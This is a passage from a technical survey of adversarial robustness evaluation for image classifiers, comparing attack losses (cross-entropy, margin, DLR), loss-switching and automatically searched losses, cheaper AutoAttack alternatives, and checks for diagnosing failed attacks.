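Newer networks resemble TRADES. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, ran each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately on two highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks. The DLR attack alone left 67.78 and 67.35 percent robust accuracy, and the full ensemble left 67.73 and 67.31, so the other three attacks together broke only about five more images out of 10,000 on each network.

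These comparisons understate the value of running all four attacks, because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which one will be strongest. Square Attack was the strongest or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST networks, where targeted DLR was up to 5.6 points behind it. But across all the deterministic models, Square Attack was up to 70 points behind the strongest attack, and FAB was up to 59 points behind.

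#### The overlap between cross-entropy and the margin loss

Liu and colleagues, who developed the SDM attack, measured how much attacks with different losses overlap in the images they break. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using PGD with cross-entropy and an attack with a margin loss, each with 500 steps and a budget of 8/255. Both attacks broke the same 54.71 percent of the images. PGD alone broke another 1.84 percent, and the margin attack alone broke another 1.57 percent.

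The two attacks together therefore broke 58.12 percent of the images, 1.57 points more than PGD alone, with twice the computation. Their individual success rates are nearly the same, but each misses more than 150 images that the other breaks.

Auto-PGD broke 0.73 percent of the images that PGD missed, while PGD broke less than 0.03 percent of the images that Auto-PGD missed. If Auto-PGD used cross-entropy, as its results suggest, then improving the optimizer mostly added to the images already broken. Changing the loss, by contrast, broke some new images but missed others that had been broken before.

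SDM, which changes its loss several times during one run, broke 58.79 percent in 500 steps. It beat the two separate attacks combined, using half as many steps.

### Why changing the loss can free a stuck attack

An attack stops making progress when every step computed from its loss leads outside the allowed set and the projection undoes it. A second loss may give a step that the projection doesn't undo.

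The earlier three-class model, on which cross-entropy misses an adversarial example, shows how combining losses can help. Within the allowed disk, cross-entropy is highest at the shift (0, 0.8), which lies on the edge. Its gradient there points straight up, so each step leaves the disk and the projection returns the attack to the same point. The margin loss's gradient is diagonal, so part of each step runs along the edge. The table shows the result of switching to the margin loss at (0, 0.8) and taking steps of length 0.2.

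| Steps since the switch | Shift | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.8) | −0.20 | Correct |
| 1 | (0.12, 0.79) | −0.09 | Correct |
| 2 | (0.22, 0.77) | −0.01 | Correct |
| 3 | (0.29, 0.75) | 0.04 | Wrong |

Under an L-infinity budget, the attack gets stuck when most pixels are at the edge of their allowed range. Switching losses moves one of these pixels only if the new gradient has the opposite sign there, as with the pixel in the running example that cross-entropy darkens and the margin loss brightens.

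The order of the losses can matter. In the earlier one-dimensional model with margins of −1 + 0.8x and −1 − 1.5x, the margin loss gets stuck at x = 1 from any start above 0. Cross-entropy counts both wrong classes, so it moves left, towards the error, from any start below about 0.27. At x = 1 both losses push right, so switching to cross-entropy there would not help. Cross-entropy is therefore more useful as the first loss, before the attack has moved far in one direction, and the margin loss as the second.

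### Fifty steps each, or a hundred with one?

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, by Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, compares combined losses with the best single loss using equal compute. Their attack divides 100 PGD steps into two or three equal stages, each with its own loss, and each stage starts where the previous one ended. To isolate the effect of the loss, they started from the unmodified image and used a fixed step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget, with no momentum or restarts.

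Fifty steps on cross-entropy followed by 50 on the margin loss beat 100 steps on any single loss on all 25 networks tested. The gain over the best single loss was 0.4 to 2.6 points, and was largest on ImageNet. The next table shows robust accuracy for seven CIFAR networks that Croce and Hein also tested, with AutoAttack's figures for comparison.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Cross-entropy, then margin | Cross-entropy, margin, DLR | AutoAttack |
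|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-50 | 52.24 | 52.59 | 50.29 | 50.27 | 49.25 |
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabeled data | 62.09 | 60.86 | 60.00 | 59.97 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10, pre-training | 57.38 | 56.61 | 55.41 | 55.35 | 54.92 |
| CIFAR-10, faster adversarial training | 46.28 | 47.44 | 45.33 | 45.32 | 44.83 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.47 | 54.21 | 53.45 | 53.41 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-100, stopped early | 20.89 | 20.42 | 19.33 | 19.32 | 18.95 |
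| CIFAR-100, pre-training | 33.17 | 30.84 | 29.43 | 29.36 | 28.42 |

On these seven networks, using all three losses in one run closed 61 to 75 percent of the gap between the best single loss and AutoAttack, without extra steps.

Switching losses helps only if the losses are different enough. Switching from the margin loss to DLR halfway through changed the result by at most 0.06 points on any of the 25 networks. Adding DLR as a third stage after cross-entropy and the margin loss gained less than 0.1 points. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that a third stage may leave each loss too few steps to reach its plateau.

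Auto-PGD's better step-size rule didn't make up for using only one loss. On all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, the three-loss attack with its fixed step beat untargeted Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and on DLR, as well as untargeted FAB. Its average lead over the best of them was 0.42 points. AutoAttack uses the stronger, targeted versions of DLR and FAB, so this result doesn't show that one run of the three-loss attack can replace AutoAttack. The three-loss attack was only slightly stronger than GAMA when both used GAMA's step-size schedule. The difference was at most 0.2 points on 14 networks and 1.1 on the other, which used geometry-aware training.

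Antoniou and colleagues also report that alternating between the losses beat two other ways of combining them. When the model is confident, cross-entropy adds little to the gradient of a plain sum. In the running example, its weight on the true class's logit is 0.02, while the margin loss's is 1, so the gradient of their sum would be almost the same as the margin loss's. Changing the loss over time avoids having to balance the two.

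The paper's example of a margin attack getting stuck doesn't work with the printed numbers. It uses three classes with linear scores and a Euclidean budget of 0.4, but the nearest misclassified point is about 0.5 away, so no attack could succeed. The paper's measurements on trained networks don't depend on this example.

Margin Decomposition and the Probability Margin Attack, described earlier, also change their loss partway through a run.

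### Making the ensemble cheaper

AutoAttack is slow because it spends most of its time on images it can't break. On one of the two networks that Pan and colleagues examined, it used an average of 5,344 forward passes per image. About 68 percent of the images survived the three gradient-based attacks, and Square Attack then used 5,000 queries on nearly all of them. These queries account for almost two thirds of the forward passes. Pan and colleagues give running times of about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics card for the two most robust CIFAR-10 networks.

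The attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses only the margin loss and varies the starting points instead. As in Output Diversified Initialization, each restart begins by following the gradient of a random combination of the logits, with a weight between −1 and 1 for each class. After the first restart, the attack more often samples weights with the same signs as those that led to successful attacks.

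This works because the useful signs differ between models. On 11 defended networks, the successful starting directions weren't random, and on some networks they raised the true class's logit. An attacker who always began by lowering that logit would have missed them.

At each restart, the attack also drops the most difficult remaining images, which are those with the lowest margin loss, and the share it drops grows with each restart. A dropped image counts as robust, so dropping one that the attack could still have broken can only make the reported robust accuracy too high. Liu, Cheng and colleagues report lower robust accuracy than existing methods on all of nearly 50 models, with a tenth of the iterations on average.

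Pan and colleagues' Constraint Relaxation attack also uses only the margin loss, targeting a few likely wrong classes in turn. It temporarily allows perturbations larger than the budget. With a budget of 8/255, it runs 150 steps for each target, as follows.

1. For the first 10 steps, the limit rises to 12/255 and the step size is 4/255.
2. For the next 20 steps, the limit returns to 8/255, apart from one step at 4/255 that pulls the perturbation back from the edge.
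3. The cycle repeats four more times. Each time, the step size and the extra allowance are half as large as before.

After every step, the attack cuts the perturbation back to 8/255 and checks whether the resulting image fools the model, so every success it reports is within the original budget.

This attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 RobustBench models, with about 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The gains in strength are small, usually between 0.05 and 0.2 points on the CIFAR-10 models for which Pan and colleagues print results. When they ran the attack without relaxing the budget on six top-ranked networks, its results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. So on these networks, a targeted margin attack with a good step-size schedule is about as strong as the ensemble.

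These results suggest that trying different targets and starting points can replace trying different losses, at least on models that have already withstood AutoAttack. The two attacks that need less computation don't include a gradient-free method, so they would not have exposed a defense like k-winners-take-all.

### When all the attacks miss the same images

An ensemble helps only where its members fail on different images. In the measurements by Liu and colleagues, PGD on cross-entropy failed on 43.45 percent of the images and the margin attack on 43.72 percent. Both attacks failed on 41.88 percent of the images, compared with the 19 percent expected if their failures were independent.

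Many of those images probably have no adversarial example within the budget. The overlap isn't enough to determine how many, because two attacks with the same weakness would also fail on the same images. SDM broke at least 0.67 percent of the images that both other attacks had missed, so at least that share did have adversarial examples.

Rerunning an ensemble doesn't fix a weakness that its attacks share. Pan and colleagues ran AutoAttack with 100 different random seeds on 18 images that their attack had broken and AutoAttack had not. It failed every time on 10 of the images. On each of the other eight, it succeeded in 5 to 47 percent of the runs.

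AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the k-winners-take-all defense by about 10 points, because its three gradient-based attacks were all weak against that defense and one short run of Square Attack could not make up for their weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. They argue that no fixed set of attacks is enough and that an evaluator has to adapt the attack to each defense by hand.

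## Can a program find a better loss than a person?

A program can test thousands of losses, and the best ones it finds are stronger than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, usually by one or two points. Losses that people designed later do about as well. Against unusual defenses, automatic search has found much stronger attacks, but much of that gain came from changing other parts of the attack.

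### Evolving a formula

In *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*, Xia, Li and Li (2021) let a program build the loss from simple parts. A formula can use the logits z, a label vector q (1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere), and the constants 0 and 1. It can combine them with twelve operations: addition, multiplication, negation, absolute value, inverse, square root, square, exponential, logarithm, maximum, sum and softmax. If the result has one entry per class, the program adds up the entries.

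The search is genetic programming, which improves a population of formulas by selection and random change:

1. Generate 100 random formulas.
2. Run ten steps of PGD with each formula on 1,000 images. Its score is the share of images that the model misclassifies, and a formula that produces invalid numbers scores zero.
3. Draw groups of three formulas at random and keep the best of each group.
4. Swap parts between some of the survivors, change others at random, and return to step 2, for 50 generations.

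The score is the misclassification rate itself, which genetic programming can maximize directly because it needs no gradient.

A search tests at most about 5,000 formulas, which takes up to 50 million gradient computations, compared with 3 million for running cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR for 100 steps each on all 10,000 test images. When Xia and colleagues ran the search 15 times on each of six networks, only 65 of the 90 searches found a loss that beat the best of the three known ones.

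### What the winning formulas do

Xia and colleagues simplified their best results into five formulas. Here σ is the softmax function, and the names BS1, BS2 and BS5 are theirs.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| BS1 | exp( 10 σ(z) / max σ(z) ) |
| BS2 | exp( −max σ( z + 2σ(5z) ) ) |
| BS5 | exp( −max( σ( exp( σ(exp(z) + z) + 1 ) + z ) + 1 ) ) |
| Squared distance | ( σ( σ(2z) + z − q ) − q )² |
| Product | σ( −σ(2z · exp(z)) ) · ( σ(2z) + 2q ) |

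The gradients of these formulas explain why some of them work. The next table gives the shares of the upward push that go to the runner-up, third and fourth classes, at the two sets of logits used in the earlier comparisons.

| Loss | Logits (10, 6, 4, 2) | Logits (6, 5.8, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.62, 0.28, 0.10 |
| BS1 | 0.88, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.00, 0.00 |
| BS2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 |
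| Squared distance | 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 |

Cross-entropy spreads its gradient over more classes as the gap between the top two logits closes, while these three losses found by search concentrate theirs on the runner-up, as do MIFPE and the probability margin. In BS2, this comes from the term 2σ(5z), which makes the gap about six times as large near a tie, so a change in either of the top two logits affects the loss far more than a change in any other logit. The squared-distance formula is close to the loss that Schwinn and colleagues designed by hand for Jitter.

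BS1, BS2 and BS5 don't use the label. They push down the model's confidence in whichever class it currently predicts, which lowers confidence in the true class only while the prediction is correct. If the first class is the true one, the logits (6, 5.8, 5, 4) and (5.8, 6, 5, 4) give the same loss, although only the first prediction is correct. Once the image crosses the boundary, the loss pushes it back. These losses are therefore inconsistent in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues, and an attacker who uses one has to check the prediction after every step and save the first misclassified image.

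BS5 also changes when the same constant is added to every logit, although the prediction does not. At the logits (2, 1.8, 1, 0), the runner-up gets 97 percent of the upward push. Adding 4 to every logit gives (6, 5.8, 5, 4), where the runner-up gets 62 percent, the same as under cross-entropy. A logit above about 88 makes exp(z) overflow in 32-bit arithmetic. All 17 networks in the study were adversarially trained, which usually keeps logits modest, so the experiments would not have revealed this weakness.

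### Do the found losses work on other networks?

A loss that fits one network too closely is still useful against that network, because the attacker can check whether each adversarial example works. Reusing the loss on other networks requires testing it on networks that were not used in the search. Xia and colleagues ran the five formulas on seven such CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 steps of PGD and of Auto-PGD and budgets of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255. Only three of the 210 results were worse than the best of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, all on a standard adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 12/255, where cross-entropy was the strongest of the older losses.

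The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for five of the seven networks. The last column is AutoAttack's figure for the first three networks and the lowest figure on RobustBench for the other two.

| Network | Best of the three older losses | Best found loss | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.77 | 50.07 | 49.25 |
| Extra unlabeled data | 60.60 | 59.80 | 59.53 |
| Pre-training | 56.39 | 55.13 | 54.92 |
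| Adversarial training, stopped early | 55.33 | 53.80 | 53.42 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.91 | 43.61 | 43.21 |

With one untargeted run of 100 steps, the found losses closed 67 to 86 percent of the gap to the reference figures. The comparison slightly favors them, because it uses the best of ten results for the found losses and the best of five for the older ones. But even the weakest found loss beat the best older loss by at least 0.3 points on all seven networks in this setting.

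The gain comes from the loss, not the step-size schedule. Every loss was tested with both PGD and Auto-PGD, and for a loss found by the program, switching from PGD to Auto-PGD changed the result by less than 0.2 points at 8/255.

Hand-designed losses have since caught up with those found by search. On the networks trained with early stopping and with fast adversarial training, MIFPE left 0.18 and 0.04 points less robust accuracy than the best loss found by search. It also works on networks whose logits would make BS5 overflow.

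### Searching for a sequence of attacks

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, kept the existing losses and searched for the best order to use them in. Their attack is a chain, usually of three attacks, in which each starts from the image the previous one produced. For L-infinity budgets, the program fills each link with one of six attacks or a blank that does nothing, and chooses one of eight budgets and one of eight step counts, which makes about 90 million possible chains of three. Each attack has a fixed loss, so the program can't pair that loss with a different method.

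The search used a genetic algorithm that rewards a low robust accuracy and a low number of gradient computations. It tried about 420 chains on 4,000 training images and took three GPU-days. The best chain for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was:

1. 50 steps on the targeted margin loss, for each of nine wrong classes.
2. 25 more steps of the same attack.
3. 125 steps on the untargeted margin loss.

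All three stages use the full budget of 8/255, and the chain needs 800 gradient computations per image. Mao and colleagues describe the last stage as a margin attack that helps attacks based on cross-entropy, but their appendix defines the first two with a margin loss as well. If so, the winning chain does not use cross-entropy, though the last stage of their ImageNet chain does.

On seven CIFAR-10 defenses, most of which the search had not used, the chain left robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.68 points lower than AutoAttack did, with about a sixth of the gradient computations. On two ImageNet networks, it left robust accuracy 1.7 and 2.1 points lower, but the tests used only 1,000 images, so the differences come to about 17 and 21 images. Searching again for each network lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.2 points, so one search was enough and repeating it would not be worth three GPU-days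 per network.

The main gain came from chaining attacks. Mao and colleagues also searched for the best set of separate attacks and found a targeted margin attack, cross-entropy PGD and an untargeted margin attack. With the same 800 gradient computations, this set left robust accuracy 0.2 to 0.9 points higher than the chain did. The best single attack, the targeted margin attack with 900 computations, was weaker than this set on every network.

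The evidence that the genetic algorithm itself matters is less clear. The algorithm found a chain that left 49.18 percent robust accuracy, compared with 52.09 percent for random search, but random search tried only 100 chains.

When the attack had to produce one specific wrong class, the search favored cross-entropy instead of the margin loss. The resulting chains had success rates only 0.15 to 0.25 points higher than ordinary PGD on three networks.

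### A new search for each defense

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents A³, a program that adapts an attack to a given defense, as researchers do by hand. It can change the attack method and its settings, the loss, and the network through which it computes gradients. For example, it can remove a layer that hides gradients or replace it with a smooth approximation. It checks every resulting image on the original network.

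The program chooses among five losses. The table shows them in untargeted form, with their values on the running example.

| Loss | Quantity the attack maximizes | On logits | On probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | not available | 0.02 |
| Margin (called hinge) | highest wrong score minus the true class's | −4 | −0.96 |
| True class only (called L1) | minus the true class's score | −10 | −0.98 |
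| DLR | margin divided by the gap between the first and third scores | −0.67 | −0.98 |
| Logit matching | squared distance from the original image's scores | 0 | 0 |

Each loss comes in three forms: untargeted, targeted at the n most probable classes, and the difference between the two. Counting logits and probabilities as separate options gives 27 variants for each value of n. The program first looks for the version of the network that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack is left. The program then searches twice more for attacks that break the remaining images.

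#### What the search gained and what it cost

Yao and colleagues tested 24 defenses. A³ found 3.0 to 50.8 points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them, and the two found about as many on the rest. The table gives robust accuracy in percent and the time in minutes on one graphics card, including the search time for A³.

| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | AutoAttack, time | A³, time |
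|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects images when the model is unsure | 77.64 | 39.54 | 101 | 404 |
| k-winners-take-all | 19.82 | 11.11 | 49 | 211 |
| JEM with image compression and a layer that hides gradients | 15.27 | 5.24 | 261 | 825 |
| Detector for attacked images | 6.25 | 3.07 | 110 | 558 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled data | 59.53 | 59.51 | 638 | 857 |
| Feature scattering | 36.74 | 37.11 | 381 | 1,028 |

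Yao and colleagues report that the attacks A³ finds are often about twice as fast as AutoAttack, not counting the time to find them. Over all 24 defenses, searching and attacking took about 256 hours, compared with 109 for AutoAttack. On the five highly ranked adversarially trained networks, the extra time changed the result by less than 0.1 points.

The largest gains were on defenses that hide gradients, act randomly or reject suspicious images. On the defense that rejects images when the model is unsure, A³ combined Square Attack on DLR with Auto-PGD on the probability margin. To beat this defense, an attacker must make the model give a wrong class a high probability, which is close to what the probability margin measures. With eight attacks instead of three, A³ lowered robust accuracy to 26.87 percent, compared with the 31.6 percent the defense's developers had reached with attacks designed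 for it.

People still did better on two other defenses. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the detector in the table to zero percent by hand, while A³ reduced it to 3.07 percent. On an adversarially trained version of k-winners-take-all, they reached 0.16 percent and A³ reached 2.31 percent. For the second test, Yao and colleagues had excluded Tramèr and colleagues' method from the search.

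#### How much of the gain came from the loss?

To measure the effect of the loss, Yao and colleagues limited the search to two losses, untargeted cross-entropy and the true-class loss on logits. On the nine defenses they attacked with a budget of 4/255, the search's score fell by 3 points on average. In another test on the same defenses, they kept the losses of four older attacks fixed and tuned the other settings. The tuned attacks were 5.5 points stronger than the best one with default settings, and they typically took more and larger steps.

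The two tests show that, on some defenses, settings matter at least as much as the loss. They don't rank the components exactly, because they use different attacks and different measures. Yao and colleagues attribute the 10-point gain on JEM with compression mainly to removing the layer that hid the gradients.

#### How often did another loss win?

Yao and colleagues list the three attacks that A³ chose for each defense. The first choice is the most informative, because the second and third can be arbitrary when no attack breaks any of the remaining images. On two of the 24 defenses, the first choice was FAB, which has a built-in loss. On the other 22, the first choice used the margin nine times, the true-class loss six times, DLR five times and cross-entropy twice, though never plain untargeted cross-entropy, the usual default.

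Some of the variants are the same loss under another name, however. The difference between the targeted and untargeted true-class losses is a targeted margin, and so is the corresponding difference for cross-entropy. Maximizing −p_y takes PGD along the same steps as cross-entropy. Regrouping the 22 choices by what they do gives:

| What the loss does | Times it came first | Expected from random choice |
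|---|---|---|
| Margin between logits or probabilities | 13 | 7.3 |
| DLR | 5 | 4.4 |
| Cross-entropy, untargeted or targeted | 3 | 4.4 |
| Other | 1 | 5.9 |

The last column is calculated as if the program picked the loss, its form and the type of score independently. Margins won more often than chance predicts. Cross-entropy won about as often as chance predicts, so the counts only weakly support Yao and colleagues' argument against using it as the default. The best attacks for a defense also tend to be nearly equal in strength, so the winner may be only slightly stronger than the next attack.

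In the search, Yao and colleagues didn't test whether any of these choices would work on another defense. They started from scratch each time and suggest learning across models as future work.

### Attacks written by language models

The earlier programs choose from options that people wrote down. A language-model agent can write new attack code, so it could in principle invent a loss. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents break published defenses. It includes 51 implementations from 46 papers and 24 defenses that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyze. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half of its normal value.

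Their agent gets the defense to run on an image, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and extends that to an iterative one. The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and broke 11 of the 51 defenses (21 percent). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 rewritten defenses (75 percent). The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

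Most failures happened before the choice of loss could matter. The best agent failed to break 40 defenses. It failed at the first step on 20 of them and at the second on nine. For the other 11, it got a gradient but couldn't turn it into a successful attack. In one of these cases, it had written its own gradient function, which returned the sum of the pixel values. Carlini and colleagues don't report results by loss.

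The agents also failed on some networks that no known attack would break by this standard. The TRADES network classifies about 85 percent of unmodified images correctly, so an agent would have to lower its accuracy below 43 percent, but AutoAttack lowers it only to about 53 percent. The best agent lowered it to 57.2 percent. PGD on plain cross-entropy lowers accuracy slightly further on the full test set, so the agent's attack was probably no stronger than ordinary PGD.

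Pang and colleagues' first network resists cross-entropy but not targeted DLR, so it would have been a good test of whether an agent thinks to change the loss. None of the agents broke it, but they have no recorded accuracy under attack for it, so they probably never got a working attack to improve.

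## How can an evaluator tell that the loss is at fault?

An attack can miss an adversarial example because of the attack's loss, step size or number of steps, or because of randomness in the model. Six checks help separate these causes, though none proves that a model is robust.

In an invented but realistic example, a CIFAR-10 network classifies 880 of 1,000 test images correctly. After 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with a budget of 8/255, it still classifies 610 correctly, so its developer reports 61.0 percent robust accuracy.

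The evaluator should first make sure that the attack keeps every image that fooled the model. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that PGD in four popular attack libraries returned the last image of a run, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. When they repeated the original test of the k-winners-take-all defense, the attack found and then discarded an adversarial example on 23 percent of the images.

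### Count the zeros in the gradient

For each image that survived the attack, the evaluator computes the cross-entropy gradient and counts the entries that are exactly zero. In the example, every entry is zero for 120 of the 610 surviving images, so the survival of those 120 is not evidence of robustness.

Repeating the count with the margin loss helps locate the problem. If only cross-entropy has zeros, as in the example, it has saturated. If both losses have them, a layer inside the network is probably blocking the gradient, and a new loss won't help.

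The loss may still be at fault when the count is low. The true-class term of cross-entropy's gradient rounds to zero at a logit gap of about 17, far below the gap at which the whole gradient does, so the evaluator should record the gaps as well. In the example, another 300 survivors have gaps above 17 and gradients that are nonzero but point the wrong way. Gradients can also mislead an attack without any rounding problem. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models, after checks for numerical anomalies.

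### Rescale the logits

The evaluator multiplies the logits by several positive constants before computing cross-entropy and reruns the attack each time. Rescaling doesn't change the model's predictions, so any change in measured robust accuracy comes from the attack.

| Factor on the logits | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy in the example | 79.5 | 61.0 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

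The drop of almost 20 points at a factor of 0.1 is strong evidence of saturation. The small rise at 0.01 is normal, because very small logits spread the gradient over more wrong classes.

This check is useless for DLR and for PGD on the margin loss, because a constant factor doesn't change the path of either attack. Even with cross-entropy, it can miss saturation. Lee and Chandrakasan divided the logits of a small saturated CIFAR-10 network by 10, 50 and 100. Accuracy under the one-step attack at 8/255 fell from 14.04 percent to between 3.51 and 4.51 percent. But at 4/255, with random noise added before the single step, accuracy rose slightly, from 29.81 to about 30.4 percent, so the noisy attack alone would not have revealed the saturation.

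### Compare the losses image by image

The evaluator runs the attack on all the images with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, using the same starting points, number of steps and step-size rule for each. A second cross-entropy run with new starting points shows how many results change by chance.

| Loss, 100 steps | Images still correct | Broken here but not by the first run | Broken by the first run but not here |
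|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, first run | 610 | | |
| Cross-entropy, new start | 607 | 9 | 6 |
| Margin | 389 | 236 | 15 |
| DLR | 396 | 231 | 17 |

The margin loss breaks 236 images that cross-entropy missed, far more than chance would explain, and 224 of them have logit gaps above 17. If 1,000 steps of cross-entropy still leave 604 images unbroken, too few steps can't explain the misses either.

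Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show a shorter procedure in *RobustBench*, the software package that accompanies the leaderboard. Their example uses 50 images, of which the model classifies 46 correctly. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy breaks 19 of these, and Auto-PGD on DLR then breaks one of the remaining 27. This gives the correct worst case, but it doesn't show how many of the 19 images DLR would have broken by itself. To diagnose a loss, an evaluator has to run each loss on every image.

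Sometimes DLR is at fault. Pintor and colleagues tested a defense called deep neural rejection, which adds an extra class for suspicious images. Against this defense, Auto-PGD left 2 percent robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 20 percent with DLR. The model gives nearly equal scores to images unlike its training data, so DLR's denominator becomes tiny and the loss saturates.

All three losses can share a weakness, as they did on the network with max-margin training, so the evaluator should add at least one targeted run.

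### Repeat the loss in 64-bit arithmetic

Converting only the logits to 64-bit numbers before computing cross-entropy keeps the true-class term from rounding to zero up to a logit gap of about 37. The rest of the network can stay in 32 bits, so the check adds little computation. In the example, robust accuracy falls from 61.0 to 51.8 percent, so rounding causes at least 9 points of the overestimate.

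The figure stays well above the margin loss's 38.9 percent because many of the gaps exceed 37, so an unchanged figure would not rule out saturation. It also would not show that cross-entropy gives the wrong classes good weights, because higher precision doesn't change those weights.

### Enlarge the budget

With a large enough perturbation budget, every attack should succeed. If each pixel value between 0 and 1 can change by 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same uniform gray. The model gives that gray image a single label, so a perfect attack could fail only on images of that class, which make up about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set.

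In the example, the evaluator raises the budget to 128/255 and starts from the unmodified images. The margin loss breaks all of them, but cross-entropy leaves 170 unbroken, including the 120 with zero gradients. Since no more than about 100 could survive a perfect attack, cross-entropy has certainly failed on some of the 170.

An attack's failure at a huge perturbation budget doesn't prove that the accuracy reported at a small budget is wrong. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on the perturbation against six published robust models, using ten images for each. With both cross-entropy and DLR, the attack failed on at least two images for every model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. That judgment seems too harsh for the network trained with extra unlabeled data, because the automated search by Yao and colleagues barely improved on AutoAttack's result. It is more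 convincing for confidence-calibrated adversarial training, where the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. That model kept 90 percent accuracy at 8/255, well above the 73.71 percent of the top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

### Try an attack without gradients

Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, so a saturated gradient doesn't affect it. If it breaks more images than a gradient attack does, something is wrong with the gradient attack. In the example, Square Attack with 5,000 queries leaves 452 images unbroken, while the gradient attack leaves 610 with cross-entropy and 389 with the margin loss. The network's gradients are therefore useful, and the fault is in the cross-entropy loss.

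If Square Attack had beaten all three losses, the evaluator would have to suspect the model's gradients instead, as with k-winners-take-all. Square Attack doing worse is only weak evidence that the gradients are reliable, because searching without gradients is hard and can fail even when the gradients are misleading.

The diagnosis for the invented network is saturated cross-entropy, because restarts and extra steps barely help the attack, shrinking the logits helps a great deal, and the margin loss succeeds with the same settings on images whose gaps are large.

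### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues turned similar checks into six yes-or-no indicators that a program can compute.

| Indicator | Positive when | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | A saturated loss or a layer without a usable gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10 percent or more, on average, at 100 random points very near the image | Randomness, or outputs that jump |
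| Silent success | An earlier image fooled the model, but the returned one doesn't | A bug in the attack |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for 1 percent or more of the loss's total improvement | Too few steps or a poor step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the real one | An attack that ignores part of the defense |
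| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a budget | A loss that leads the attack to a dead end |

Evaluators compute the two gradient and stability indicators on ten images before the attack, and the next three indicators after it. If the attack is still failing, they check the unconstrained attack last.

The indicators for unavailable gradients and unconstrained attack failure point most directly to the loss. Both were positive for a network trained with defensive distillation on MNIST. Its robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 99 percent with cross-entropy and 0 percent with DLR. The indicator for incomplete optimization was negative for this network, because a loss that never changes looks the same as one that has converged.

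Too few steps can also make the unconstrained attack fail. Pintor and colleagues tested an ensemble of networks whose developers had used only ten PGD steps. The unconstrained attack failed on three of ten images, and the indicator for incomplete optimization was positive on all ten. With 100 steps and the same loss, robust accuracy fell from 48 percent to zero. An evaluator should therefore make sure the attack runs for enough steps before blaming the loss.

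### Planting an adversarial example

Another approach is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, change the defended network so that every image has an adversarial example, then check whether the original attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Draw 999 random images inside the allowed set and one at a corner of it, where every pixel has changed by the full budget.
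2. Run them through the network without its last layer, and train a new two-class last layer that separates the corner image from the others. If no such layer exists, skip the test image.
3. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original ones.
4. Attack the new model. The corner image is a valid adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95 percent of the images. The evaluator also tries random images from the allowed set, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy.

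The test flagged the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defenses with known weaknesses. For one defense, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example only 4 percent of the time. The evaluation code had let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less.

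The third step preserves saturation, so the test can expose a loss that fails because of large logits. But the new model has only two classes, so the test can't detect a loss that fails by favoring wrong classes the attack can't reach. DLR also can't run on a two-class model.

Two evaluations wrongly passed the test. One was for feature scattering, a defense that looks more robust than it is under both cross-entropy and the margin loss. Random guessing succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in that case, so the test was too easy. The other evaluation's attack used the model's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes turned a wrong prediction into a correct one. The planted model makes no mistakes on unmodified images, so this bug had no effect in the test.

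### Average loss curves can mislead

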